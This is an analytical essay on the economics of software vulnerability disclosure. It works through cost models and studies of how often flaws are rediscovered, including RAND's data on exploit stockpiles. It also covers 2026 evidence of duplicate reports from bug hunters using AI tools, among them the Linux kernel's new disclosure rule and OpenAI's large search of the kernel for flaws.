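*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) puts the maker's choice of when to patch into a formula, which neither Rescorla nor Swire did. In its model, a body such as CERT/CC sets how long it will keep the flaw secret, and the maker decides when to release a patch. According to the summary in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models, the best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because it makes the maker patch sooner.

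A much simpler example than theirs, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose a patch costs the maker $60,000 if it is made in 60 days and $30,000 if it is made in 120, and that halving the time always doubles the cost. Users lose $1,000 a day while few attackers know of the flaw, and $10,000 a day if it is public and still unpatched. The maker loses only a quarter as much as its users do, through lost sales and angry customers.

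Without a deadline, the maker does best by patching on day 120. The patch costs $30,000 and users lose $120,000, for a total of $150,000. With a 60-day deadline, the maker patches on day 60 to avoid the heavier losses afterwards, and the total falls to $120,000, the lowest possible with these figures. Publication on the first day leads to the earliest patch of the three cases, on about day 38, but also the highest total, roughly $474,000.

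Now suppose that every attacker who would use the flaw knows about it from the start. Users lose $10,000 a day whether or not anyone publishes, and the maker patches on day 38 either way. The deadline no longer adds pressure, because publication would not make anything worse. The two usual arguments for publishing, that attackers already know and that publication forces a repair, therefore conflict in this example, because publication forces a repair only by threatening to inform attackers who do not yet know. In practice some pressure would remain, because a maker may not notice secret attacks and publicity embarrasses it even if no attacker learns anything. But anyone who relies on that pressure has to explain why it requires publishing technical details and not just announcing that a flaw exists.

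### Counting different kinds of attacker

These models mostly treat attackers as a single group, or as insiders followed by everyone else. Swire's interviews suggest that it is more useful to divide attackers into experts and the low-skilled, because publication affects the two groups differently.

The harm that publication adds, before allowing for faster patching, is a sum over the kinds of attacker. For each kind, multiply four things:

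number of attackers × share who do not yet know × share of those who would take the exploit up × damage each does while systems stay open

"Attackers already know it" is a claim about the second term. If that share is zero for every kind of attacker, publication adds no harm. If it is zero only for experts, the harm added through low-skill attackers can still be very large.

Suppose there are 20 expert groups, half of which already know of a flaw, and each group that knows breaks into 10 targets over the 300 days that systems stay vulnerable. That makes 100 break-ins. If a researcher then publishes a working exploit, all 20 groups have it, and their break-ins rise to 200. Of 5,000 low-skill attackers, none of whom had the exploit before, 1,000 use it to break into 2 targets each, which adds 2,000. The total rises 22-fold, from 100 to 2,200. If break-ins are spread evenly over time, publication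 avoids increasing the total only if it cuts the time that systems stay vulnerable from 300 days to just under 14.

The table keeps these numbers and changes only who has the exploit beforehand.

| Who already has the exploit | Break-ins over 300 days if it stays secret | Break-ins over 300 days once published | Publishing breaks even if systems stay open for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert groups | 100 | 2,200 | 14 days |
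| All the expert groups | 200 | 2,200 | 27 days |
| All the expert groups and 100 of the 1,000 low-skill attackers | 400 | 2,200 | 55 days |
| Half the expert groups and all 1,000 low-skill attackers | 2,100 | 2,200 | 286 days |
| Everyone who would use it | 2,200 | 2,200 | 300 days |

In the second row, every competent criminal group and spy agency has the exploit, which seems to be what most people who use the argument mean by "attackers already know". Publication still multiplies the break-ins by eleven. When the 1,000 low-skill attackers have it too, publication informs only ten more expert groups, and shortening the window by about two weeks offsets the added harm. Once those ten also know, any shortening is a gain. Levy described this last case when he said that most of the exploits on his company's site were already in popular newsgroups, which, if true, suggests that the site did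 little harm by publishing them.

The harm depends on what is published as well as on who already knows about the flaw. If the researcher describes the flaw but withholds the exploit, and low-skill attackers can't break in without one, only the ten remaining expert groups gain. Break-ins double to 200, and publication breaks even at 150 days instead of 14. These figures hold only until someone else publishes an exploit.

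All this assumes that break-ins occur at a steady rate, which favors the case for publication. A thousand people with an automated tool may attack most of their targets in the first week. A patch that ends the exposure on day 14 would then prevent hardly any of the 2,000 extra break-ins. Rescorla similarly argued that a worm released soon after disclosure would do great damage even if most machines installed patches automatically.

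### If experts do more damage

Defenders of publication can reply, much as Weld Pond answered Ranum, that an expert break-in does far more damage than a low-skill one. Giving each expert break-in more weight in the formula can account for this.

If an expert break-in does ten times as much damage as a low-skill one, the 100 break-ins under secrecy count as 1,000 units of damage. After publication, 200 expert break-ins count as 2,000 and the low-skill ones add another 2,000. Damage rises fourfold instead of 22-fold, and publication breaks even at 75 days. If an expert break-in is a hundred times as bad, the break-even point is about 136 days. It never exceeds 150 days, however much worse expert break-ins are, because publication has doubled the number of expert groups with the exploit.

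If all 20 expert groups already know, the reply becomes much stronger. At ten times the damage, publication breaks even at 150 days, and at a hundred times, at about 273 days. Even a modest improvement in patching then outweighs a large amount of petty crime. Weld Pond's argument therefore works only if experts do most of the damage and nearly all the experts who would attack already have the exploit.

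Valuable targets may also patch faster than the rest. If an expert break-in does twenty times as much damage as a low-skill one, and half the groups already know of the flaw, secrecy leads to 2,000 units of damage. If publication then leads the experts' targets to close the hole in 30 days and everyone else in 150, the experts do 400 units of damage and the low-skill attackers 1,000. The total falls by 30%, although many more small organisations suffer a break-in. Rescorla also expected valuable targets to patch relatively quickly, but noted that they often still take days or weeks. Most attackers first hear of the flaw during that period.

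### Costs and benefits outside the sums

The formula counts everything that newcomers do with a published exploit as extra harm, but some of them would otherwise have spent the week attacking through an older flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure makes attacks on a flaw spread faster and further but does not change the total volume of attacks. To the extent that attackers merely switch exploits, the 2,000 in the example is too high.

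Groups that already have an exploit may also hurry to use it up once the flaw is public. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites modelling work by Axelrod and Iliev on the best time to use a stockpiled exploit. But Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys, but Not the Way You'd Think* points out that once a script is out, competition from low-skill attackers reduces what those groups can earn.

Defenders are limited too. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, modelled a firm that decides whether to disclose flaws in its product, and stressed that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure helps hackers work out the flaw. If only some customers patch faster, they gain while the others face the added harm. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds a limit on how many flaws an organisation can deal with at once. In that model, AI tools find flaws faster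 than staff can check, patch and test them, and staff get worse at choosing what to fix first as the queue grows. Publishing one more flaw then delays the repair of others, which someone considering each flaw separately would miss.

The models also leave out effects that would favour publication. Fear of exposure might lead makers to write better software in the first place, and the benefit would extend to future products. Rescorla left this out because he saw no good data for it and some anecdotes against it. In Arora and colleagues' model, the deadline affects how quickly a maker repairs a known flaw, not how many flaws it creates. Swire thought that openness does lead to better software. He argued that makers, especially those with market power, hide more than is good for everyone else, and that outside criticism improves a system over time.

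Researchers also learn from each other's published work. A detailed account of a flaw can reveal a whole class of similar ones, or suggest a defence against all of them, which could easily outweigh a few hundred break-ins. Rescorla said that his argument was mainly about routine, familiar kinds of flaw, and that research into new classes of vulnerability, or into automatic ways of finding them, might well be worthwhile. But this benefit seldom depends on publishing quickly. In *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, Shostack observed that academic researchers need exploit code but do not need it soon. A researcher could publish the exploit a year later, when most systems have the patch, and still teach her colleagues nearly as much.

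## Counts of how often two parties find the same vulnerability

Attackers don't publish lists of the flaws they know about, so researchers can't directly count how many of them honest researchers have also found. Studies since Rescorla have instead counted flaws that two people reported to the same maker, or flaws in a secret collection that outsiders later made public. The resulting rediscovery rates range from under 1% to 40%.

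### Flaws that two people reported

In 2005, Ozment answered Rescorla in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which usually name whoever reported a flaw. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 covered 288 flaws and credited somebody for 182 of them. Where Microsoft named several people, Ozment read their public reports or wrote to them to check that they had not worked together. They had found the flaw independently in 14 of the 182 cases, or 7.7%.

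People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so Ozment could only see rediscoveries made before Microsoft released its patch, which usually took less than three months. He could date the second report in just five cases. Two came within about ten days of the first report, one after six weeks, and two more than a year later. He knew of the last two only because Microsoft had taken so long to patch those flaws. Microsoft may also have left some later finders out of its credits.

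In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Over three years, the programmes paid for 501 reports on Chrome and 190 on Firefox. According to CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery*, 15 of 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25%, had more than one independent finder, and the rate for Firefox was similar. But a bounty programme typically pays only the first person to report a flaw, so someone who suspects they are second may not report it.

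A much higher figure came from Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these, 340 had at least one independent duplicate, which is 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was only 2 flaws in 57. (They also quote a different figure from Finifter and colleagues' paper, a mean of 4.6% for Chrome.)

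These numbers come from a revision that Herr and colleagues published in October 2017. Their first version, published that July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, objected that a merged entry in Chrome's bug tracker does not show that two people found the flaw. Herr and colleagues conceded the point in Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get*, explaining that they had relied on the tracker's own "duplicate" labels. Many of those labels came from reports filed by ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

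For the revision, they checked Chrome's duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the version the general public uses, and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had found the flaw. Chrome's rediscovery rate fell from 13.8% (468 of 3,397 flaws) to 10.8% (195 of 1,798). A similar check lowered Firefox's rate from 17.1% to 14.0%. They still counted flaws found by both an outsider and ClusterFuzz, an automated tool, which seems reasonable because attackers can run such tools too.

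In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Makers patch many flaws within weeks, and the reports then stop whether or not people are still finding the flaw, so a month without a rediscovery doesn't mean that a flaw is probably safe.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, allowed for this by considering only the flaws still unpatched on each day. They had more than ten times as many records: 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox, up to September 2022. Even among unpatched flaws, the chance of rediscovery fell steeply in the first days and then levelled off into a long tail. They took this to mean that people quickly find a limited pool of easy flaws, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

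Atefi and colleagues used rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. They concluded that flaws in Chromium's public version are harder to find than those in its test versions, because testers have already removed many of the easy ones. People rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in the public version and 4.3% of those in the test versions. But about six and a half times as many outsiders reported flaws in the public version (1,297 against 198), and those flaws stayed unpatched for about six and a half times as long (81 days on average against 12), yet the rate only doubled. In Firefox, the public version had the lower rate, 9.3% against 12.4%, although developers also patched its flaws somewhat sooner, which left less time for rediscovery.

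### A secret collection compared with the public record

In all these studies, both finders told the maker about the flaw. In 2017 RAND published figures on exploits that their owners had kept from the public. The exploits belonged to a group of exploit writers that RAND calls BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. RAND received details of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the flaws had become public. Another 20 to 30 exploits were withheld because they were too sensitive to share.

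About 40% of the vulnerabilities in BUSBY's collection had become public. That share appears to include the 3.9% that BUSBY disclosed itself, in which case outsiders account for about 36%. Another 38% were still secret, including some in abandoned products that nobody will ever patch. About 10% were no longer in current versions because the maker had rewritten the code for other reasons, and RAND could not determine the status of the rest. The exploit writers whom RAND interviewed believed that most of their exploits stopped working because of such rewriting, but in BUSBY's collection discovery by outsiders was more than three times as common.

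RAND estimated how long exploits stay secret from the 127 that had a known date of discovery and were clearly either secret or public. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those that had become public would have made the estimate too short. RAND instead used the standard method for medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. For each age, it took the exploits that had stayed secret that long, calculated the share that stayed secret past that age, and multiplied the shares together to get a curve. On this curve, a quarter of the exploits were public within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three-quarters within 9.5 years. To cover the exploits that were still secret, RAND fitted a model with a constant risk of discovery, which gave a mean life of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

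RAND also calculated how much of a stockpile becomes public in a given period if its owner regularly removes the exploits that are already public. The share was 0.87% for 90 days and 5.76% for a year, compared with 40% for all 14 years together. The yearly figure is the median of the shares that became public in each one-year period, though CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* reported it as the chance that somebody else will find and disclose a hoarded flaw within a year, and many others have read it that way. The figure is also hard to reconcile with RAND's own survival curve. If a quarter of exploits are public within 1.5 years and the risk is steady, about 17% should be public within one year. Even the model with a mean life of 6.9 years implies about 13%.

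Medians are especially misleading for short periods, because in many of them no exploits die. When RAND used 30-day periods, the median was zero, even though exploits had died in some of them. The survival curve gives too high a figure, because it leaves out exploits that disappeared through rewriting or whose status was uncertain. For exploits like BUSBY's, a yearly figure between 6% and 17% seems more defensible than 5.76% alone.

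Risk Based Security, a company that sold vulnerability data, said in a 2017 post that Flashpoint now hosts that RAND's low collision rate seemed implausible at first glance and was impossible to validate because the data was closed. Herr and colleagues agreed that the small, secret dataset made effective peer review very difficult. The objection is fair, though RAND could hardly have published the whole list without exposing the roughly 80 flaws that were still secret. It could perhaps have listed the ones that were already public.

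Open data has problems too. Risk Based Security compiled its own data set from Microsoft's credits, partly to show how easily the choice of data can bias the result. In that set, one flaw from 2014 had nine credited finders. Microsoft had also credited one researcher twice for a single flaw because he had submitted it through two bounty businesses, and someone counting carelessly would treat that as a rediscovery.

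### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it compares | Share found more than once | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Reports to Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% | Finders after the patch, and finders whom Microsoft did not credit |
| Finifter and colleagues | Reports on Chrome | 2.25% | Second finders who did not report |
| Herr and colleagues | Reports of mostly serious flaws in four products | 12.7% | Finders after the patch, and duplicates that nobody recorded |
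| Atefi and colleagues | Reports on the public versions of two browsers | 8.6% and 9.3% | Finders after the patch, and finders who kept quiet |
| RAND | One group's secret exploits and the public record | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% in 14 years | Flaws that other groups also keep secret |

For Chrome or its open-source base, Chromium, alone, researchers have published duplicate discovery rates of 2.25%, 13.8%, 10.8% and 8.6%. The browser and the number of people searching it for flaws changed over those years, but much of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers included and what they counted as a duplicate.

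Record-keeping can make the count too low or too high. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, independently found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so even this well-known rediscovery is missing from Herr and colleagues' count. People connected with Apple and Cisco told them that companies may not record flaws that their own staff find and fix. The count can also be too high, because some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names.

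Problems with the records can't explain the whole difference between RAND's figures and the rest. Three months after the first report, people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's 0.87% for 90 days. Even if RAND's median is several times too low, a wide gap remains. Most likely, the flaws are of different kinds. A bug tracker includes whatever flaws people come across, even those that could never be made into a working exploit. BUSBY kept flaws that its experts had judged worth exploiting, and RAND suggests that such groups look in different places and use different methods than public bug hunters do.

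BUSBY's purchases fit this explanation. It had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those became public, on average in less than a year and a half. Other people may be more likely to find the same vulnerabilities that freelancers find and sell, but nine exploits are too few to show this.

Severity is a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to find. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, told Herr and colleagues that hunters had rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades. Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws were among the most often rediscovered in both browsers. Bounties are higher for severe flaws, so more people may look for them. RAND found no significant difference in how long exploits lasted based on the type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit or whether the source code was open,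 though its sample may have been too small to reveal one.

The bug-tracker figures are therefore more relevant to a researcher who has found an ordinary browser flaw with ordinary tools, and RAND's are more relevant to an agency with an elaborate exploit. But neither set shows which flaws attackers know about. RAND used public discoveries as a stand-in for those of a rival government and called this "a weak assumption". Two secret groups might find the same flaws more often than RAND's figures suggest, because they want access to the same targets and use similar techniques, or less often, because a group that already has a few usable flaws in a product has little reason to search for more. A flaw that RAND classed as secret may also have been known to any number of people who were saving it for a hacking contest or a customer.

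Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected the public version, compared with 79% of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, which seldom appeared in outsiders' reports. With only 55 exploited flaws, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that honest finders may overlap more with one another than with attackers.

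### Estimating how many flaws there are

Rescorla's doubts about rediscovery depended on flaws being plentiful, which not everyone accepts. RAND cites the security expert Dan Geer, who argued in 2014 that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them, and Schneier, who thought they were plentiful.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on flaws. Suppose one search of a program finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 10 in common. One-eighth of the second search's flaws had already turned up in the first. If those 80 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first search must have found about one-eighth of the total, so the program contains about 800:

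total = (flaws in first search × flaws in second search) ÷ flaws in both = (100 × 80) ÷ 10 = 800

This works only if both searches cover the same code and nobody adds or removes flaws between the searches. Someone must also be able to tell when two reports describe the same flaw. The searches must not influence each other, and every flaw must be equally easy to find.

The last of these assumptions is badly wrong for software. Suppose the program contains 1,900 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find and 1,800 are hard. The first search finds 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy and 60 hard. On average, they will have 8 easy flaws in common (40 × 20 ÷ 100) and 2 hard ones (60 × 60 ÷ 1,800). The totals are again 100 and 80 flaws with 10 in common, so the formula again gives 800, less than half the true number. The overall rediscovery rate of 10% is also misleading, because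 an easy flaw from the first search has a 20% chance of turning up in the second, and a hard one only about 3%.

Searches also influence each other. Ozment listed several reasons why people find the same flaws: they use similar tools, they concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and when somebody discovers a new kind of flaw, they all look for more like it. Between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, which had just become a fashionable target. RAND's interviewees described the same behaviour, and one compared it to children's football, where everyone runs after the ball. Estimates of the total number of flaws come out too low when searchers crowd together like this, and too high when they avoid each other. RAND suggested that exploit writers should examine the most complex, or in one researcher's words "the most annoying",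 parts of a program if they want to stay ahead of bug hunters.

Ozment also tried to estimate a total without using overlaps. He traced 39 flaws in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, released in 1997, and fitted models of how discovery slows as flaws run out. The estimates from the two best-fitting models were that about 4 or 11 flaws remained. He later replaced this analysis with one based on more data, in which the rate of discovery still declined, but later and more slowly. If the later analysis is right, people can run out of flaws to find in old code that changes little, contrary to what Rescorla found in most of his data.

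Rediscovery also depends on how hard people search. In the example with 800 equally easy flaws, if the second search found 160 of them, about 20 would be among the first 100, so the rediscovery rate would double from 10% to 20% even though the program hadn't changed. All the counts here come from before AI tools did much of the searching, so current rates could be quite different.

### One group or any group

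Even if two groups rarely find the same flaws, a particular flaw is not necessarily likely to be secret, because there may be many groups. Suppose 20 groups of expert attackers are interested in a program, and each has a 5% chance of knowing about a particular flaw. If they search independently, the chance that none of them knows about it is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

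So "attackers already know it" is probably true if it means that some group knows, and almost certainly false if it means that most of them do. Any particular group has a 95% chance of not knowing, and there is about a 92% chance that no more than two of the 20 know. On average, publication would tell 19 of them something new. (The 5% is invented. RAND's 5.76% looks similar, but it compares one group's exploits with everything that outsiders made public in a year, not with the holdings of a single rival.)

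The 64% also depends on the groups searching independently. If they all used identical methods, either all of them or none would find a given flaw, and the chance that somebody knows about it would be only 5%. A mixture of easy and hard flaws is more realistic. Suppose one flaw in ten is easy to find, and each group has a 32% chance of knowing about an easy flaw and a 2% chance of knowing about a hard one. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one group knows about a flaw drops from 64% to about 40%. That chance is nearly 100% for an easy flaw and about 33% for a hard one. A researcher with good reason to think her flaw is easy can be confident that some attacker has it, but about 14 of the 20 groups would still not have known about it until she published.

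### The dispute over government stockpiles

Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so that they can break into other people's computers, which leaves their own citizens open to the same attack. In the United States, officials weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who helped to design it, told CyberScoop that its designers had kept in mind that others might discover whatever the government could. The process therefore leans towards telling the software's maker. His reasoning is a cautious version of the claim that attackers already know.

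RAND's figures are the best evidence against disclosure. Clary (2017) argued in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that if government exploits last as long as BUSBY's, prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit, and a process that discloses hardly anything may be working as it should. An agency with 100 such exploits would lose about 6 of them to public discovery in a year by RAND's median, or about 17 by its survival curve. To protect the public from rivals who might find those flaws first, the agency would have to disclose all 100, because RAND found no feature that predicts which ones outsiders will find.

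A critic can reply that the greater danger is a flaw that a hostile group also finds and keeps secret, because makers patch the flaws that become public. RAND had no way to count these secret finds. If 20 rival groups each had an independent 5% chance of knowing each flaw, about 64 of the agency's 100 flaws would be known to at least one group. Someone defending the stockpile could still truthfully say that any one rival probably knows only about five. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, whom Clary quotes, saw "no clear evidence" that Russian and Chinese exploits overlap with American ones, but there is no good public evidence against an overlap either.

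In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) holds. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this claim from the revision because no public research shows what government-held flaws are like. In a footnote to the revision, they note that one of five serious flaws in a leak of NSA tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers had already turned up in somebody else's attacks. They advise treating the implied 20% rate sceptically, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's collection had leaked.

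The leak also exposed a risk that rediscovery rates don't measure, because a thief doesn't need to find the flaw again. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, cited that year's WannaCry and NotPetya attacks as a reminder that criminals can use the same flaws as governments if nobody patches them. Clary accepted that theft makes stockpiling riskier.

RAND offered another argument for keeping flaws secret. If attackers can usually find a different flaw that works just as well, patching one protects people only modestly. Project Zero defends publication on nearly the same assumption, which also implies that publishing a flaw does little harm.

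A low rediscovery rate gives an agency a reason to keep a flaw secret from the software's maker, but an independent researcher does not share that reason. The agency would lose a useful exploit by reporting the flaw, whereas the researcher would lose nothing and might get it fixed. For the researcher, a low rate mainly means that the maker can take longer over the patch and that publishing the details would teach attackers more.

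## Duplicate findings by people searching with AI

In 2026 many of the people who search for vulnerabilities started using the same few large language models (LLMs) to find them, and maintainers of open-source software began to receive reports of the same flaw from several people at once. These duplicate reports are the best recent evidence for the argument, and some maintainers now assume that attackers already know about any flaw an AI tool finds.

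### Several reports of one flaw

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security. He said his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching with LLMs. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what an LLM had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that the companies running these models train them on users' input, so one researcher's discovery might appear in a model's output to another user.

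Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that independent discovery was the bigger risk, since a model that finds a flaw for an honest researcher can find it for a criminal too. He concluded that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known". The next day Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, said that he and his colleagues were seeing several independent groups, all using LLMs, report the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

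Three weeks later, in the same thread, Bagnall (2026) gave a rough figure for Samba, free software that lets Linux machines share files with Windows ones. He said people were reporting "maybe a third of valid security bugs" more than once, compared with 7.7% in Ozment's count and 12.7% in Herr and colleagues'. This was his impression, given without totals or dates, and he did not separate flaws found with AI from the rest. Still, Samba's true rate would match the older ones only if his estimate were far too high. He also thought that the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". If so, a duplicate report is a good sign that a flaw is real.

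A participant posting as ROI AI, from a company's sales address, had seen little evidence of duplicates. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or duplicate. If all twelve were valid and Samba's rate applied, the chance of no duplicates would be under 1%. But Bachmeyer pointed out that many maintainers no longer answer bad reports, so silence proves little. (He also suspected that he was arguing with a chatbot.)

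Part of the rise in duplicates may come from more people searching rather than from shared tools. Doubling the number of searchers roughly quadruples the number of pairs who could find the same flaw. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study of a bounty platform that gained researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic, where valid duplicates rose disproportionately. AI has also brought in new searchers. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, although many of the new reports that platforms receive are worthless.

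### The Linux kernel's rule

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have turned the argument into a written rule. They already had a narrow version in their documentation, where an older text of *Security bugs* told people to report flaws privately unless they were public or "trivial to discover", for example with a widely available scanner. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", which in effect treats LLMs like those scanners. That month Alan Coopersmith told the oss-security mailing list that maintainers of the kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree with Stanley.

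The kernel's guide now includes a rule for bugs found with AI, and Torvalds merged an expanded version in November. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Someone who finds a bug with AI posts the fix on the public mailing lists, where all kernel changes go, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public fix. According to the guide, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", and "keeping it private would protect nobody".

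The second of these statements is too strong, and the rule itself is more careful. The developers treat the existence and location of the flaw as common knowledge, but assume that many people still lack a way to trigger it. Otherwise there would be no reason to hide the reproducer. The guide also tells reporters to doubt any AI finding for which the tool cannot produce a working reproducer. An attacker who found the same bug with the same kind of tool would therefore probably have a reproducer too, so withholding it mainly hinders attackers who have not found the bug themselves. The public fix gives those attackers a starting point.

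Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, gives a more practical reason for working in public. Automated tests and an automated reviewer check many of the fixes posted on the lists. A fix sent privately misses those checks and ends up on the lists anyway. This would be a reason to avoid embargoes even if no attacker knew about the bug.

### OpenAI's search of the kernel

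In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the current kernel code. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 distinct flaws that let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine. The company had a working exploit and a draft patch for each. (An attacker would still need some other way to get the limited account.)

*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the stages of OpenAI's AI search of the Linux kernel. AI agents first picked 5,034 pieces of code to examine, about 7% of the kernel. In 12 hours they listed 2,308 possible flaws, and in another 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of them on test machines. They then wrote 1,169 exploits that gained full control, of which 948 remained after OpenAI removed duplicates. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits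 used a different flaw from the one assigned, so OpenAI tightened its checks.

The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. The 948 flaws would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at the prizes hacking contests have paid for similar exploits, although no contest would buy that many.

Other people were working on the kernel at the same time, so the run offers a rough test of how much one searcher's finds overlap with what is already public. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the position at the end of the ten-day study:

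| Status after ten days | Flaws | Share of the 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the main kernel code | 61 | 6.4% |
| Patch in preparation | 43 | 4.5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 31.5% |
| None of these | 545 | 57.5% |

If no flaw appears in two rows, 403 of the 948, or 42.5%, had some public trace. That is far more than any of the older studies found over so short a time. But it is not a rediscovery rate, because OpenAI itself sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches. The kernel's rule is that fixes for AI-found bugs go on the public lists, so some of the 403 may be public only because OpenAI reported them. Radar Digital says that the figures "also reflect" independent work by kernel developers, without saying how much. Developers also fix many bugs without noticing that they are exploitable, and such a fix doesn't show that anyone already knew about the security flaw.

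The true rate of independent discovery could therefore be well below 42.5%. It could also be higher, because the figure doesn't include anyone who found one of the other 545 flaws and kept quiet. A better test would count separately the flaws that were public before OpenAI sent its first report and those that other people reported afterwards without having seen OpenAI's work.

The kernel evidently has many flaws, so by Rescorla's reasoning different searchers should rarely find the same ones, but the overlap may still be large. The most likely explanation is the crowding that Ozment described. OpenAI's agents chose to search 7% of the code because it looked promising, and other people's agents may well have chosen much of the same code.

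### From duplicates to attackers

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, makes the boldest case for the argument. He used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, and for years he told new colleagues that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because the finder was offering rare insight and secrecy. He now thinks neither is worth much. He writes that attackers don't need to read about a flaw because "they can ask their own LLM".

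But he also writes that the hard part is now working out which possible flaws are real, rather than finding them, and that attackers probably have the same trouble. This weakens his case, because an attacker with 2,000 unchecked candidates doesn't yet know which ones will work, and a maintainer's public fix confirms one of them without the attacker having to check it. A group with agents like OpenAI's would save little time, though, since those agents did most of their checking in 30 hours.

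The larger gap in the evidence is that criminals do not send reports to maintainers, so duplicate reports do not show how often attackers find the same flaws. Bachmeyer's criminal with the same tool was hypothetical. Still, if two honest researchers find the same flaw, it is fairly easy to find with current tools, which makes it more likely that an attacker has found it too. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much more likely.

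Suppose a program has 2,000 flaws, 100 of which are easy to find. Someone who searches it with a common AI tool has a 20% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. On average she finds 20 easy flaws and 19 hard ones, so about half of her finds are easy. But two such searchers will have about 4 easy flaws in common and only 0.2 hard ones, so a flaw that both of them report is easy about 95% of the time.

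Suppose ten attackers have each searched the program with the same tool. If one honest researcher has reported a flaw, the chance that at least one attacker has also found it is about 50%. If a second researcher reports it too, the chance rises to about 86%. Bachmeyer's advice to drop the embargo when a duplicate arrives therefore looks reasonable if the only question is whether any attacker knows about the flaw. But each attacker still has only a 19% chance of having found it, so publication would reveal the flaw to about eight of the ten.

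The result also depends on how many attackers are searching. With two attackers instead of ten, the chance that at least one has found the flaw is about 34%, even after the duplicate finding. Maintainers have no way to count the attackers searching the same code, although they can count duplicates.

### Shared tools and private ones

Samba's rate is about four times Ozment's, but shared tools do not raise the overlap evenly, so the other old rates cannot simply be multiplied by four. Doing so would raise RAND's yearly figure from 5.76% to 23%. Two people who run the same model on the same code may both find nearly everything the model can detect, and both will miss the rest. Their overlap with an expert who works by hand, or with a spy agency that has its own tools, may not change at all.

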